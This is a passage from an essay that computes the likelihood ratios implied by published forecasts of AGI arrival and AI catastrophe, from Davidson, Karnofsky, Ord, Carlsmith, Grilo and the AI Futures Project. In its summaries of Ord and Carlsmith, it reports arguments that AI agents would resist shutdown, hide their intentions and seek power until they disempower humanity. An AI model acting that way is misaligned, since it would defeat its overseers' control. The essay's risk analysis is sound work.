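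With v = 1, the chance that the next trial fails is (1/p + n − 1) / (1/p + n). The trial after that has one more failure behind it, so both the top and the bottom of the fraction go up by 1. Multiply m of these fractions together and everything cancels except the first top and the last bottom. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of AGI within m more years:

m / (m + n + 1/p − 1).

For p = 1/300, n = 64 and m = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2%. Setting p = 1/2 gives 16/81, or 20%, the same as Laplace's rule.

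The 1 in 300 is a judgment. Davidson looked at reference classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, and technologies that transformed work and society. These led him to favour a p between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, which gives between 1.5% and 8.9% by 2036. No other input matters as much. With one virtual success, 1 in 300 amounts to even odds that AGI takes more than 299 years, so the median date is 2255. (Epoch AI gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, but 4% is the answer for 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would give 15%.)

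When p is this small, 64 years of failure make little difference. They lower the chance of success in the next year from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, whereas under Laplace's rule they lower it from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. A probability well below 5% for AGI by 2036 therefore has to come mostly from expecting, before anyone had tried, that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

Instead of a calendar year, Davidson also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or as a 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system. Both quantities were growing quickly, so the ratio of trials through 2036 to past trials would be far higher than the 16 to 64 for calendar years. The central estimate for 2036 rises to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computation.

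He gives each of the three definitions a weight of 30% and leaves 10% for AGI being impossible. Multiplying 0.3 by the sum of 4%, 8% and 15% gives 8.1%, close to his published 8%. The full calculation also gives some weight to a start date of 2000 and adjusts the weights for the failures so far. His published figures for later dates are 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100.

### Dividing Karnofsky's forecast by the prior

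| AGI or transformative AI by | Davidson's central prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Implied ratio | Ratio from Davidson's low and high priors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | more than 10% | at least 1.3 | 11 (from 1%), 0.5 (from 18%) |
| 2060 | 13% | about 50% | 6.7 | 32 (from 3%), 3 (from 25%) |
| 2100 | 20% | about two thirds | 8 | 38 (from 5%), 3.7 (from 35%) |

Karnofsky remarks that Davidson's probabilities are lower than his own "but not much lower", and that there "isn't an enormous burden of proof" for evidence about the specifics of AI. The ratios support the second remark. A ratio of 8 is just three bits of evidence, and even Davidson's low-end prior requires a ratio of only 38, compared with 176 for Karnofsky's stronger claim about the most important century. The first remark is fair for 2036, but it is an odd description of the gap between Davidson's 20% and Karnofsky's two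 thirds.

For 2036, a reader who starts from Davidson's high-end 18% would need evidence *against* AGI to come down to 10%.

### Splitting the dates into bands

None of these ratios by itself measures the strength of Karnofsky's evidence, because the claims overlap. Anything that arrives by 2036 has also arrived by 2060 and by 2100. A forecast of dates divides the future into many rival hypotheses, and the same evidence can favour some of them strongly and others hardly at all. It helps to split the two distributions into bands that don't overlap and compute the ratio of their probabilities in each band.

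| Arrival | Prior | Posterior | Posterior / prior | Compared with "later or never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 2036 | 8% | 10% | 1.25 | 3 |
| 2036 to 2060 | 5% | 40% | 8 | 19 |
| 2060 to 2100 | 7% | 16.7% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Later or never | 80% | 33.3% | 0.42 | 1 |

The fourth column divides probabilities as an intermediate step, though doing so is normally a mistake. By Bayes' theorem, each entry equals the probability of the evidence given that band, divided by the overall probability of the evidence. The overall probability is the same in every row, so it cancels when one entry is divided by another. The last column therefore contains likelihood ratios, each comparing a band with "later or never".

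The factor of 8 for "by 2100" is the average of 3, 19 and 5.7, weighted by the prior probability of each band. To agree with Karnofsky, a reader must think the evidence is 19 times as probable if transformative AI arrives between 2036 and 2060 as if it arrives after 2100 or never, but only 3 times as probable if it arrives before 2036. A factor of 19, or about 4.3 bits, is still modest, but it is more than twice the overall factor of 8, and it requires evidence that favors 2036 to 2060 over both earlier and later dates.

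### What evidence favours the middle of the century?

Davidson's prior gives transformative AI a 0.5% chance of arriving each year until 2036 and about 0.2% a year afterwards. Karnofsky's forecast rises from about 0.6% a year before 2036 to 1.7% a year between 2036 and 2060, then drops to 0.4%. Evidence that justifies moving from this prior to this forecast must indicate roughly how far away transformative AI is and how fast people are approaching it. General signs that AI is easier than people thought are not enough, because they would normally favour the earliest dates most, and the prior is already highest there.

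Davidson deliberately leaves out evidence about how close AI systems are to AGI. He admits that some people consider this evidence the most important, and that omitting it makes his near-term probabilities too high, because the AI systems of 2021 were nowhere near as capable as AGI. His framework also can't represent the belief that AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070.

Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, cites evidence that would move probability into the middle of the century, because it suggests that training a transformative model is unaffordable now but will be affordable in a few decades. The biological anchors framework estimates what it would cost to train an AI model as big as a human brain on the hardest tasks humans do, and when someone could afford it. It gives a probability of transformative AI of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

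Economic history supports the same conclusion. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and Karnofsky says this makes him especially sceptical of transformative AI by 2036. But growth has accelerated over the longer run, and one Open Philanthropy projection of that acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He offers this as a perspective on the burden of proof and warns against relying on it as a forecast.

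Karnofsky also cites a survey in which AI researchers' answers imply about a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50% by 2060 and 70% by 2100. Dividing the odds of each arrival period against "later or never" by the same odds under Davidson's prior gives factors of 6.7 for arrival by 2036, 16 for 2036 to 2060 and 7.6 for 2060 to 2100. These factors vary less between periods than those from Karnofsky's own forecast.

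The survey and the biological anchors, however, are finished forecasts, not likelihoods. If researchers say 50% by 2060, the strength of that evidence depends on how likely they would be to say it if AGI were centuries away. Karnofsky sees some signs that they "aren't thinking too hard about the matter", and respondents who answered slightly different questions gave much later dates. People who haven't thought hard might give much the same answer whether or not AGI is centuries away, so the survey could be worth much less than 16.

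More direct evidence came later from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take humans. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reports that this length was doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with about every 210 days historically. He had also seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have taken AI to eight-hour tasks by August 2025, but this didn't happen. The measurements were therefore evidence against both the older, slower trend and the fastest scenario.

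### Do the prior and the posterior belong together?

Karnofsky can't have reached his figure for 2036 by updating from Davidson's result, although he calls results like it a starting point to update from. In a 2016 blog post, five years before Davidson's report, he had already given transformative AI a better than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. Davidson chose 2036 as his main date partly so readers could compare his answer with Karnofsky's. The ratio of 1.3 is therefore best read as a comparison of two estimates.

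Davidson also says that he sometimes adjusted the inputs to his prior in light of what seemed a reasonable probability of AGI by a given year, going back and forth until the two agreed. This is a sensible way to catch an absurd input, but it may have built some of his 2021 views about AGI into the prior.

The definitions also differ. AGI as Davidson defines it could do everything PASTA does, but PASTA might arrive without being able to do every other cognitive task. The prior for PASTA should therefore be at least as high as the prior for AGI, which would make the true ratios the same or smaller. If the PASTA prior were 30% by 2100 instead of 20%, the ratio would fall from 8 to 4.7.

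"More than 10%" sets no upper limit on the probability of arrival before 2036. If Karnofsky meant 15%, the evidence would favour arrival before 2036 over "later or never" by 4.5 to 1, and the figure for 2036 to 2060 would drop from 19 to 17. The mid-century peak would remain but be less pronounced.

The prior also already counts some evidence. As Davidson notes, it is technically a posterior, because it takes into account that nobody had built AGI by 2020. The years of failure rule out past dates, but they give a likelihood ratio of exactly 1 between any two future dates, because the probability of seeing no AGI by 2020 is 1 whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2130. In the calendar-year version, the chance of AGI arriving between 2021 and 2036 was 3.5% as seen from 1956. The 64 years without AGI raised it to 4.2%, because some of the probability on earlier dates moved to that period. Karnofsky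 sometimes hears people object that researchers have been trying for decades, so why should the future be different? A sceptic can reasonably start with a lower p, but can't accept Davidson's prior and then count the failures again.

People who believe AGI will come early can make the same mistake by counting growth twice. Moving from the calendar-year figure of 4.2% to the central 8% takes a likelihood ratio of about 2, which comes mostly from the rapid growth in researchers and computation. Anyone who starts from 8% has already counted that growth. The biological anchors partly rely on computation getting cheaper and budgets getting larger, so they overlap with Davidson's compute trials. Only their estimate of how much computation a human-level system needs can be added as new evidence.

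### The same division in 2026

Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he gives roughly even odds that things go well even if humanity stays reckless. That is a forecast of how AI turns out, so it can't replace his 2021 probabilities for when transformative AI arrives.

If no system meets Davidson's definition by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures. The calendar-year version of his formula then gives a probability of 1 in 370 for the next year, 2.6% by 2036 and 3.7% by 2040.

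Current forecasts are far above this. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) reports that Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, sees a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slows development. Going from 1 in 370 to 1 in 3 requires a likelihood ratio of about 185, or 7.5 bits. The ratio falls to about 100 if the prior is instead about 0.5% a year, the rate implied by Davidson's central estimate. Christiano's forecast is also for something more demanding than AGI, so the prior should be lower and the ratio higher. Karnofsky's remark about the burden of proof was true of a claim about the whole century, but it doesn't apply to a claim about one particular year, which has a much lower prior.

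Even people who expect slower progress now need stronger evidence than Karnofsky did. The AI researcher Ege Erdil has a median of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). Reaching that forecast from Davidson's updated probability of 3.7% takes a likelihood ratio of 26. Erdil gives about 20% to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. His opponent in the debate, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, gives it more than 50%. Their odds differ by a factor of at least 4, though they agreed that their forecasts were not hugely different.

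None of these people adopted Davidson's prior, so the ratios measure how far their forecasts are from it. The AI Futures Project is a better test, because its members publish their own distributions and then revise them. Some revisions don't give a ratio, however. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moves Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as one if a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A ratio needs two probabilities for the same date, but a change in the median gives two dates for the same probability, 50%. Part of the shift also came from a new view of what the milestone requires. Kokotajlo was impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 and cut the length of task that an Automated Coder must complete reliably from three years to one.

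*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives fuller distributions. Eli Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and 50% by January 2030. Brendan Halstead gave 10% by January 2027 and 50% by January 2029. Drawing a straight line between each forecaster's two points gives roughly 19% for Lifland and 30% for Halstead by the end of 2027.

In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that all its forecasters now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. At that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

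This is a different milestone, but a company that could do without its researchers could presumably also do without its programmers, so the prior probability for the researcher should be no higher than the August figure for the coder. If "likely" means more than 50%, Lifland's revision implies a ratio of at least 4.3 and Halstead's implies at least 2.3. The true ratios are probably higher, since an AI that replaces researchers is harder to build than one that replaces programmers. Kokotajlo already gave slightly more than 50% to an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, so this method gives no useful minimum for him.

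The project also published an estimate of how probable the evidence was beforehand, which forecasters almost never do. Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as implying that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Even the most aggressive of their model's August distributions gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Evidence can't multiply the probability of a hypothesis by more than 1 divided by the probability of the evidence, so this evidence could have raised a probability as much as 25-fold, or a little more. Lifland's probability rose by a factor of about three, on the rough figures above. Surprising evidence doesn't always justify a large update, because the right size depends on how much better one hypothesis predicted the evidence than another.

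They also updated the model itself by keeping only the simulated futures that showed a 1.7-fold speed-up. In those, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher is February 2027. Conditioning this way treats 1.7 as an observed fact, but METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and uncertain evidence should move the forecast less. Also requiring the simulated futures to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May gives later dates, because it indicates that the speed-up is growing more slowly.

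In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that people expect too much from the METR report. The report is about automating AI research, whereas many people with long timelines doubt the next step, from AI that excels at AI research to AI that beats experts at virtually everything. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 rises from 20% to 60%, while the chance that the next step follows before 2028 stays at 50%. The first change requires evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6. The chance of completing both steps rises from 10% to 30%, which requires a ratio of 3.9. Someone who thought the second step nearly impossible should still think so.

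Tadepalli also questions how much of the speed-up came from AI. A company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more computation for experiments, which would also speed up progress. If that happened, the same measurement would be fairly likely even if AI had contributed much less, which lowers the likelihood ratio.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that people should have made a large part of the November update earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace of development for months. If he is right, dividing a forecaster's November odds by their August odds gives the combined strength of the METR report and any older evidence the forecaster had neglected.

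## What evidence do published estimates of AI catastrophe imply?

Karnofsky could use a prior from Davidson, but people who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe rarely have one, because they usually multiply conditional probabilities instead of updating a base rate. None of the forecasters discussed here published a likelihood ratio, so every ratio below is calculated from their probabilities.

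### Ord's 1 in 10

Toby Ord gave the simplest account of his 1 in 10 estimate of AI catastrophe in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. He sees about a 50% chance that someone will create something more intelligent than humanity this century. If that happens, he gives humanity an 80% chance of staying in charge of its future. Multiplying the 50% by the other 20% gives 1 in 10.

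The 50% estimate relies heavily on other people's opinions. In the AI chapter of *The Precipice*, reproduced in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*, Ord cites a 2016 survey of more than 300 machine-learning researchers, who on average gave AI a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. Ord warns that the survey measures what experts find plausible rather than when such AI will arrive, but he uses it as his starting point.

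Ord's estimate of 1 in 5 is his own judgment. He argues that humans control their future because of their mental abilities, so creating something smarter puts that control at risk. An AI agent that maximises a reward would have reasons to resist shutdown, acquire resources and hide its intentions. Researchers trying to give AI human values are also finding it harder than they expected. Ord says he would be "a lot less concerned" without the comparison with humans and the argument about agents. He doesn't give the probability he would assign without them, which is needed to calculate the strength of evidence his estimate implies.

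Ord comes closest to stating a prior when he remarks that the chance of humans losing control is "somewhere between 5% and 95%". Moving from 5% to his estimate of 20% takes a likelihood ratio of 4.75 in favor of losing control. Starting from 50% takes evidence of 4 to 1 against it, and starting from 95% takes 76 to 1 against. The range is too wide to show whether Ord's evidence raised or lowered his estimate.

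A critic can supply a base rate instead, but has to choose one.

| Starting point | Chance per century | Ratio needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mammal species lasts a million years | 1 in 10,000 | 1,111 |
| *Homo sapiens* has survived 2,000 centuries | 1 in 2,000 | 222 |
| Cities and writing have existed for 50 centuries | 2% | 5.4 |
| Industry has existed for about two centuries | 50% | 1/9 |

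The last three rates come up in the 80,000 Hours interview, where Ord explains why humanity's long survival is weak evidence about whether civilisation could collapse for good. He doesn't apply them to AI. The first two rates come from a past without advanced technology, so they leave out nearly every danger people have created. If a critic starts from 1 in 10,000, Ord does need evidence of about 1,100 to 1. But that figure is the critic's reconstruction from a prior Ord never held, and he objects to the practice of starting near zero and demanding proof.

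### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, estimates a 5.1% probability that AI systems that seek power in unintended ways will cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gives each of six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true, and multiplies the six together.

The last two columns of the table are calculated from his numbers. They give the probability of catastrophe given that a premise and all those before it are true, and the likelihood ratio needed to update from 5.1% to that probability.

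| Premise | Carlsmith's probability | Risk once known true | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that plans, understands its situation and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 7.9% | 1.6 |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 9.9% | 2.0 |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 25% | 6.1 |
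| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% | 11 |
| They permanently disempower almost all of humanity | 40% | 95% | 351 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | no finite ratio |

Carlsmith's estimates imply how strong some future evidence would be. If his first three premises came true and misaligned AI did a trillion dollars of damage, he should multiply his original odds of catastrophe by 11. His estimates don't show how strong his past evidence was, because he never says what he would have believed without it.

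In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note raising his estimate to more than 10%. Going from 5% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of 2.1. The note doesn't list any new evidence, but becoming certain of the first two premises in the table, without changing the others, would raise the estimate to 9.9%. The estimate could therefore double without any bad news about alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

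Even 2.1 is probably too high, because the two estimates cover different outcomes. The original 5% covers only futures in which all six premises hold, while Carlsmith's 2022 figure covers catastrophes from power-seeking AI as a whole. He says he would add a percentage point or two to the 5% for such catastrophes that don't fit the premises. Starting from 6% or 7%, the ratio is at least 1.7 or 1.5, respectively.

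The revision is also small compared with his ordinary fluctuations. He reports that his central estimate varied between about 1% and 10%, a factor of 11 in odds, depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. When he used his lowest and highest plausible numbers for every premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, a factor of 66 in odds.

Carlsmith has two more general doubts. He suspects that visions of the future as specific as this one are usually wrong, and most of the people he discusses the subject with are, like him, heavily selected for being worried about it. He tried "hazily" to account for both in his probabilities, so a critic who lowers the 5% for the same reasons counts them twice.

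The critic can use the second doubt against Ord, though. Ord says that a sceptical prior is useful only for solving a social problem, such as bias or too many false alarms. A field in which worried people mostly talk to each other may well have such a problem.

### Grilo's 1 in 10 million

A very low estimate can need strong evidence too. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo guesses that the risk of human extinction over the next ten years is about 1 in 10 million. He starts from the typical mammal species, which lasts about a million years and so has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying out in any decade. Lowering that chance to 1 in 10 million takes evidence of 100 to 1 against extinction.

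He makes the reduction partly because humans are much more resilient than other mammals. Mammal species usually die out because of competition from other species or a changing climate, and he thinks neither is at all likely to drive humans extinct. Species with large ranges also tend to last longer, and humans live all over the globe.

These are good reasons to expect humans to outlast a typical mammal, but Grilo doesn't say how much of the 100 comes from each. They also overlap, since living everywhere is a large part of why humans are resilient. The point about competition is the weakest for AI, because Ord fears that AI would be a more intelligent competitor.

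In another exchange, Grilo does give a reason that concerns AI, that humans currently have tight control of its development. He starts from a risk of 1 in a million per *year* and cuts it to a tenth, which implies evidence of only 10 to 1 against extinction. The result, 1 in 10 million per year, would come to about 1 in a million over a decade. That is ten times the risk in his other comment, although both comments contain the number 1 in 10 million.

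Someone discussing a bet with Grilo replied that mammal lifetimes are hardly relevant, since there was no significant technology for 99.99% of the past million years, and suggested that *Homo sapiens* wiping out the less intelligent hominids might be a better precedent. A forecaster can still start from mammal lifetimes, but must then count the invention of powerful technology as evidence. All of Grilo's stated reasons lower his estimate of the risk.

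Grilo says he would change his mind if, for example, AI killed a million people within a year, or if a quantitative model produced a high risk of extinction from inputs based on empirical data. He knew of no quantitative model that estimated the risk of extinction from AI at all. Carlsmith's model wouldn't qualify, because its inputs are judgments and it estimates the risk of existential catastrophe rather than extinction.

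Grilo names such evidence in advance, which few forecasters do, and this makes his view easier to test. But the absence of such a catastrophe to date only weakly supports his low number. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a forecast based on the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe current AI rather than the future systems people worry about. Carlsmith adds that more capable systems would be better at predicting which attempts to gain power people would detect, so visible failures could become rarer as the danger grew. If an AI extinction had a 50% chance of coming without an earlier disaster on the scale Grilo describes, the absence of one would at most halve the odds of extinction.

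Another forum participant, who claims to be "on the more optimistic side", puts the chance that AI kills everyone at perhaps 1 or 2%, but doesn't say over what period. If the period is the next decade, reaching 1% from Grilo's mammal prior takes a likelihood ratio of about 1,000. If it is a century, the prior is ten times higher, so the ratio is about 100.

On the decade reading, these two people differ by a factor of about 100,000 in odds, or 16.6 bits. The optimist's figure is 10 bits above the mammal prior, and Grilo's is 6.6 bits below it. Moving from the prior to either figure takes substantial evidence, and the optimist's takes more. But only Grilo chose this prior, so only his ratio describes an update that someone says they made.

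### Estimates from 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing AI laboratories of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed him. The Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* presented Hubinger's estimate alongside those of other prominent people in AI.

| Forecaster | Claim | Probability | Period reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Human extinction | More than 10% | Ten years |
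| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel-winning AI researcher | AI causes human extinction | 10–20% | None |
| Elon Musk | "The risk" | As high as 20% | None |
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, in 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% | None |

None of these estimates comes with a prior. Hubinger gives a reason for concern, namely that Anthropic still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, but he doesn't say what he would believe if it had one.

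Other leaders didn't give a probability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, thinks AI probably won't kill everyone but declined to be more exact, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that September, expects humanity to lose control permanently if it builds superintelligence "without more robust alignment". Axios reports this conditional forecast but gives no probability for the condition.

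Critics have mostly attacked the posterior probabilities. Shendruk (2026) objects in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that Hubinger's 10% estimate sounds scientific but has no data behind it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that such forecasts are far too unreliable to be useful to governments.

The missing priors are a separate problem that better data on the posteriors wouldn't solve. Published reference-class priors for an AI catastrophe range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Depending on which prior a critic picks, an estimate of 10% implies evidence of 1,111 to 1 in favour of catastrophe or almost 2 to 1 against it. Some published estimates of catastrophe may not have come from updating a prior at all. Axios suggests that inside an AI lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology.

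### Extinction, takeover and existential catastrophe

Journalists and forum users often treat these three outcomes as one. In a takeover, humans permanently lose control to AI. Some or all of them may survive, and whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe depends on what the AI does with the future. Carlsmith's sixth premise separates takeover from existential catastrophe, so his estimates imply a 5.4% chance of takeover and a 5.1% chance of catastrophe. Someone more optimistic about what AI would do with power could agree with him about takeover but put the risk of catastrophe far lower.

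An existential catastrophe in Ord's sense can leave people alive. He told 80,000 Hours that even an AI that went badly wrong might want to keep humans around, because they might be the most interesting thing within its reach. Conversely, Grilo has argued that human extinction would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe, and the person discussing the bet with him had to specify that it was about extinction only. An author's probability of existential catastrophe therefore puts no reliable limit on their probability of extinction, or vice versa.

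Comparing a prior for one outcome with a posterior for another can change the ratio a great deal. The table of starting points for Ord compares the mammal base rate, which is a rate of extinction, with his 10% for existential catastrophe. Ord doesn't say what share of these catastrophes would kill everyone, but if it were one in five, the posterior for extinction would be 2%, and the ratio would fall from 1,111 to 204.

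The estimates also cover different causes. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds it unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 includes people misusing AI that does what they tell it, or AI that makes nuclear war more likely as a side effect. Carlsmith explicitly leaves out cases in which AI gives the wrong people power. His forecast also stops at 2070, about fifty years before Ord's. The two may therefore disagree more or less than their estimates of 5% and 10% suggest.

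The time period and conditions attached to an estimate can change when other people repeat it. Hubinger wrote ">10% within the next decade". Shendruk quotes this correctly and then restates it as a chance of destruction "by 2030". If the risk per year stayed constant, 10% over ten years would be about 4.4% by the end of 2030. Keeping the 10% but moving the date to 2030 inflates the odds by a factor of 2.4, which is a larger change in odds than Carlsmith's revision.

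*Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports the 10% figure as the chance "without proper safeguards". The words Shendruk quotes don't include that condition. If the condition applies, someone who thinks proper safeguards are 50% likely, and that they would remove the danger, would put the overall risk at 5%.

### Group medians

Surveys of forecasters usually publish the group's median. Dividing the median after an event by the median before it may give a ratio that differs from every individual forecaster's, as these three invented forecasters show.

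| Forecaster | Prior | Posterior | Implied ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 10% | 11 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| C | 50% | 1% | 1/99 |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 9 |

All three forecasters changed their minds drastically, and the median of their individual ratios of posterior to prior odds is 9. But their median probability is 10% both before and after the evidence, so calculating the ratio from the medians gives 1, as if the evidence had made no difference.

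The three posteriors are the same numbers as the three priors in a different order, so an average, or any other statistic that ignores who gave which number, will show no change. The median ratio of 9 is also misleading, because it hides C, whose change of mind exactly cancels the other two (11 × 9 = 99). The only accurate summary is the list of individual ratios, which requires each person's prior and posterior. This matters most for groups whose members are as far apart as the concerned and sceptical forecasters who have debated AI risk.

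A median can also move when nobody has changed their mind. Suppose A, B and C answer 1%, 10% and 50% in the first survey. If A drops out before the second and a newcomer answers 50%, while B and C repeat their answers, the median rises from 10% to 50%. Dividing the new odds by the old gives a ratio of 9, which comes entirely from the change in respondents.

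## How large a likelihood ratio can arguments and observations supply?

Dividing a forecaster's odds by the prior odds shows how strong the evidence would have to be to justify the forecast. To judge the forecast, a reader also needs some idea of how strong evidence of that kind can be. A likelihood ratio of 11 is ordinary for a laboratory measurement but may be high for an argument about the year 2100.

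### Verbal scales

Statisticians often describe Bayes factors in words, using a scale that Harold Jeffreys devised. In *Bayes Factors* (1995), Kass and Raftery simplify this scale and then propose their own.

| Scale | Lowest grade | Second grade | Third grade | Highest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys, simplified | 1 to 3.2, "not worth more than a bare mention" | 3.2 to 10, "substantial" | 10 to 100, "strong" | over 100, "decisive" |
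| Kass and Raftery | 1 to 3, "not worth more than a bare mention" | 3 to 20, "positive" | 20 to 150, "strong" | over 150, "very strong" |

The cut-offs between categories of evidence are conventions. Jeffreys put his at powers of ten and their square roots, and Kass and Raftery call the categories a "rough descriptive statement" about scientific standards. According to StatLect's *Jeffreys scale*, two later authors renamed "substantial" as "moderate" because they thought "substantial" sounded too decisive. Standards also depend on the setting. Kass and Raftery mention an argument that forensic evidence alone should convict someone only if it brings the odds of guilt to at least 1,000 to 1.

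### What a p-value is worth

A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if some null hypothesis, such as "this drug does nothing", is true. It is tempting to read a p-value of 0.05 as odds of about 20 to 1 against the null. Sellke, Bayarri and Berger (2001), in *Calibration of p Values for Testing Precise Null Hypotheses*, show that the evidence is far weaker. Under fairly general conditions, the Bayes factor against the null is at most

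−1 / (e × p × ln p),

which is about 2.5 when p = 0.05.

If the null is true, all p-values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so their probability density is 1 everywhere. If it is false, small p-values should be more common. A simple way to model this is with the density a × p^(a − 1), where a lies between 0 and 1 and smaller values of a give more weight to small p-values. Since the density under the null is 1, this expression is also the Bayes factor against the null. It is largest when a = −1/ln p, which gives the formula −1/(e × p × ln p). The limit is 8 for a p-value of 0.01, 14 for 0.005 and 53 for 0.001.

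The formula applies only when p is below 1/e (about 0.37), the p-value is valid (uniform under the null), and the null is precise. The alternatives must also make small p-values more common in a suitably smooth way. Sellke and colleagues show that the limit at p = 0.05 rises to 3.4 if the effect can have any distribution symmetrical around zero. MacAskill's factor of about 3 for a barely significant trial falls between the formula's limit and this higher one.

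Bayesian Spectacles' *Redefine Statistical Significance Part XV* recounts that 72 researchers proposed a significance threshold of 0.005, which they said corresponds to Bayes factors of 14 to 26. A reply by 88 others pointed out that those figures assume a point null and a two-sided test. The blog's answer is that nearly everyone who calculates a p-value is running that kind of test. Both groups agreed that a single p-value near 0.05 is never strong evidence. Sellke (2017), in *On the Interpretation of P-Values*, finds that the formula works well for some one-sided tests.

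AI forecasters seldom run significance tests, but the AI Futures Project's figure of under 4% for a 1.7-fold speed-up works like a p-value. At exactly 4%, the formula limits the evidence against the distribution behind that figure to a factor of 2.9 (calculated here), well below the 25 you get by dividing 1 by 4%. A factor of 25 would be right for someone who knew only that the speed-up was at least 1.7 and had a rival theory under which this was certain. But the forecasters had an estimate of 1.7, and a theory that predicts faster progress usually spreads its probability over much larger speed-ups too.

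### Are huge ratios rare?

*Strong Evidence is Common* (Xu, 2021) argues that large likelihood ratios occur all the time. Someone once asked Mark Xu's name, and Xu answered. The prior odds that a person is called Mark Xu are, generously, 1 to a million. After hearing the answer, the questioner would probably have bet at 20 to 1 that Xu's driver's license said "Mark Xu". The implied likelihood ratio is 20 million (about 24 bits), twice the factor of 10 million that MacAskill doubted informal arguments could supply.

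In a discussion of the post, Duncan Sabien objected that the answer did not supply 24 bits, and that such an oddly specific number would intimidate some readers into believing it. Ronny Fernandez asked whether the prior was too low or the posterior too high. The division is correct, so if the ratio is wrong, one of the two must be wrong. One commenter would often be happy to take the other side of the bet, which suggests the posterior is too high. Marcello Herreshoff pointed out that the available evidence also limits how certain anyone can become. If 1 person in 1,000 were an identity thief with a perfectly forged driver's license, seeing Xu's license could not make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the name.

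The likelihood ratio of 20 million in Xu's example is easier to assess when split into two factors (calculated here). Suppose that 1 person in 21 gives a false name, chosen at random from a million. Then a real Mark Xu says "Mark Xu" with probability 20/21, and anyone else says it with probability 1/21 divided by a million, so the ratio is 20 times a million. The factor of 20, or 4.3 bits, comes from people's honesty. The other 20 bits come from the number of names available, because a false name is very unlikely to be "Mark Xu".

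If everyone who lied gave the same name, hearing that name would supply a likelihood ratio of only 20. People making up a name are more likely to think of a famous one, so another commenter would be suspicious of a stranger who claimed to be called Lee Kuan Yew, like Singapore's first prime minister.

*Weak Evidence is Common*, a partly joking reply to Xu, gives the example of asking someone whether they are evil. An evil person would also say no, so that answer shifts the odds by less than a factor of 2. According to the reply, strong evidence is common when the source is mostly honest and the answer's prior probability is tiny, as with names, capital cities and the values of mathematical expressions, but weak evidence is common when the source may well be lying or foolish, especially if the question has only two answers.

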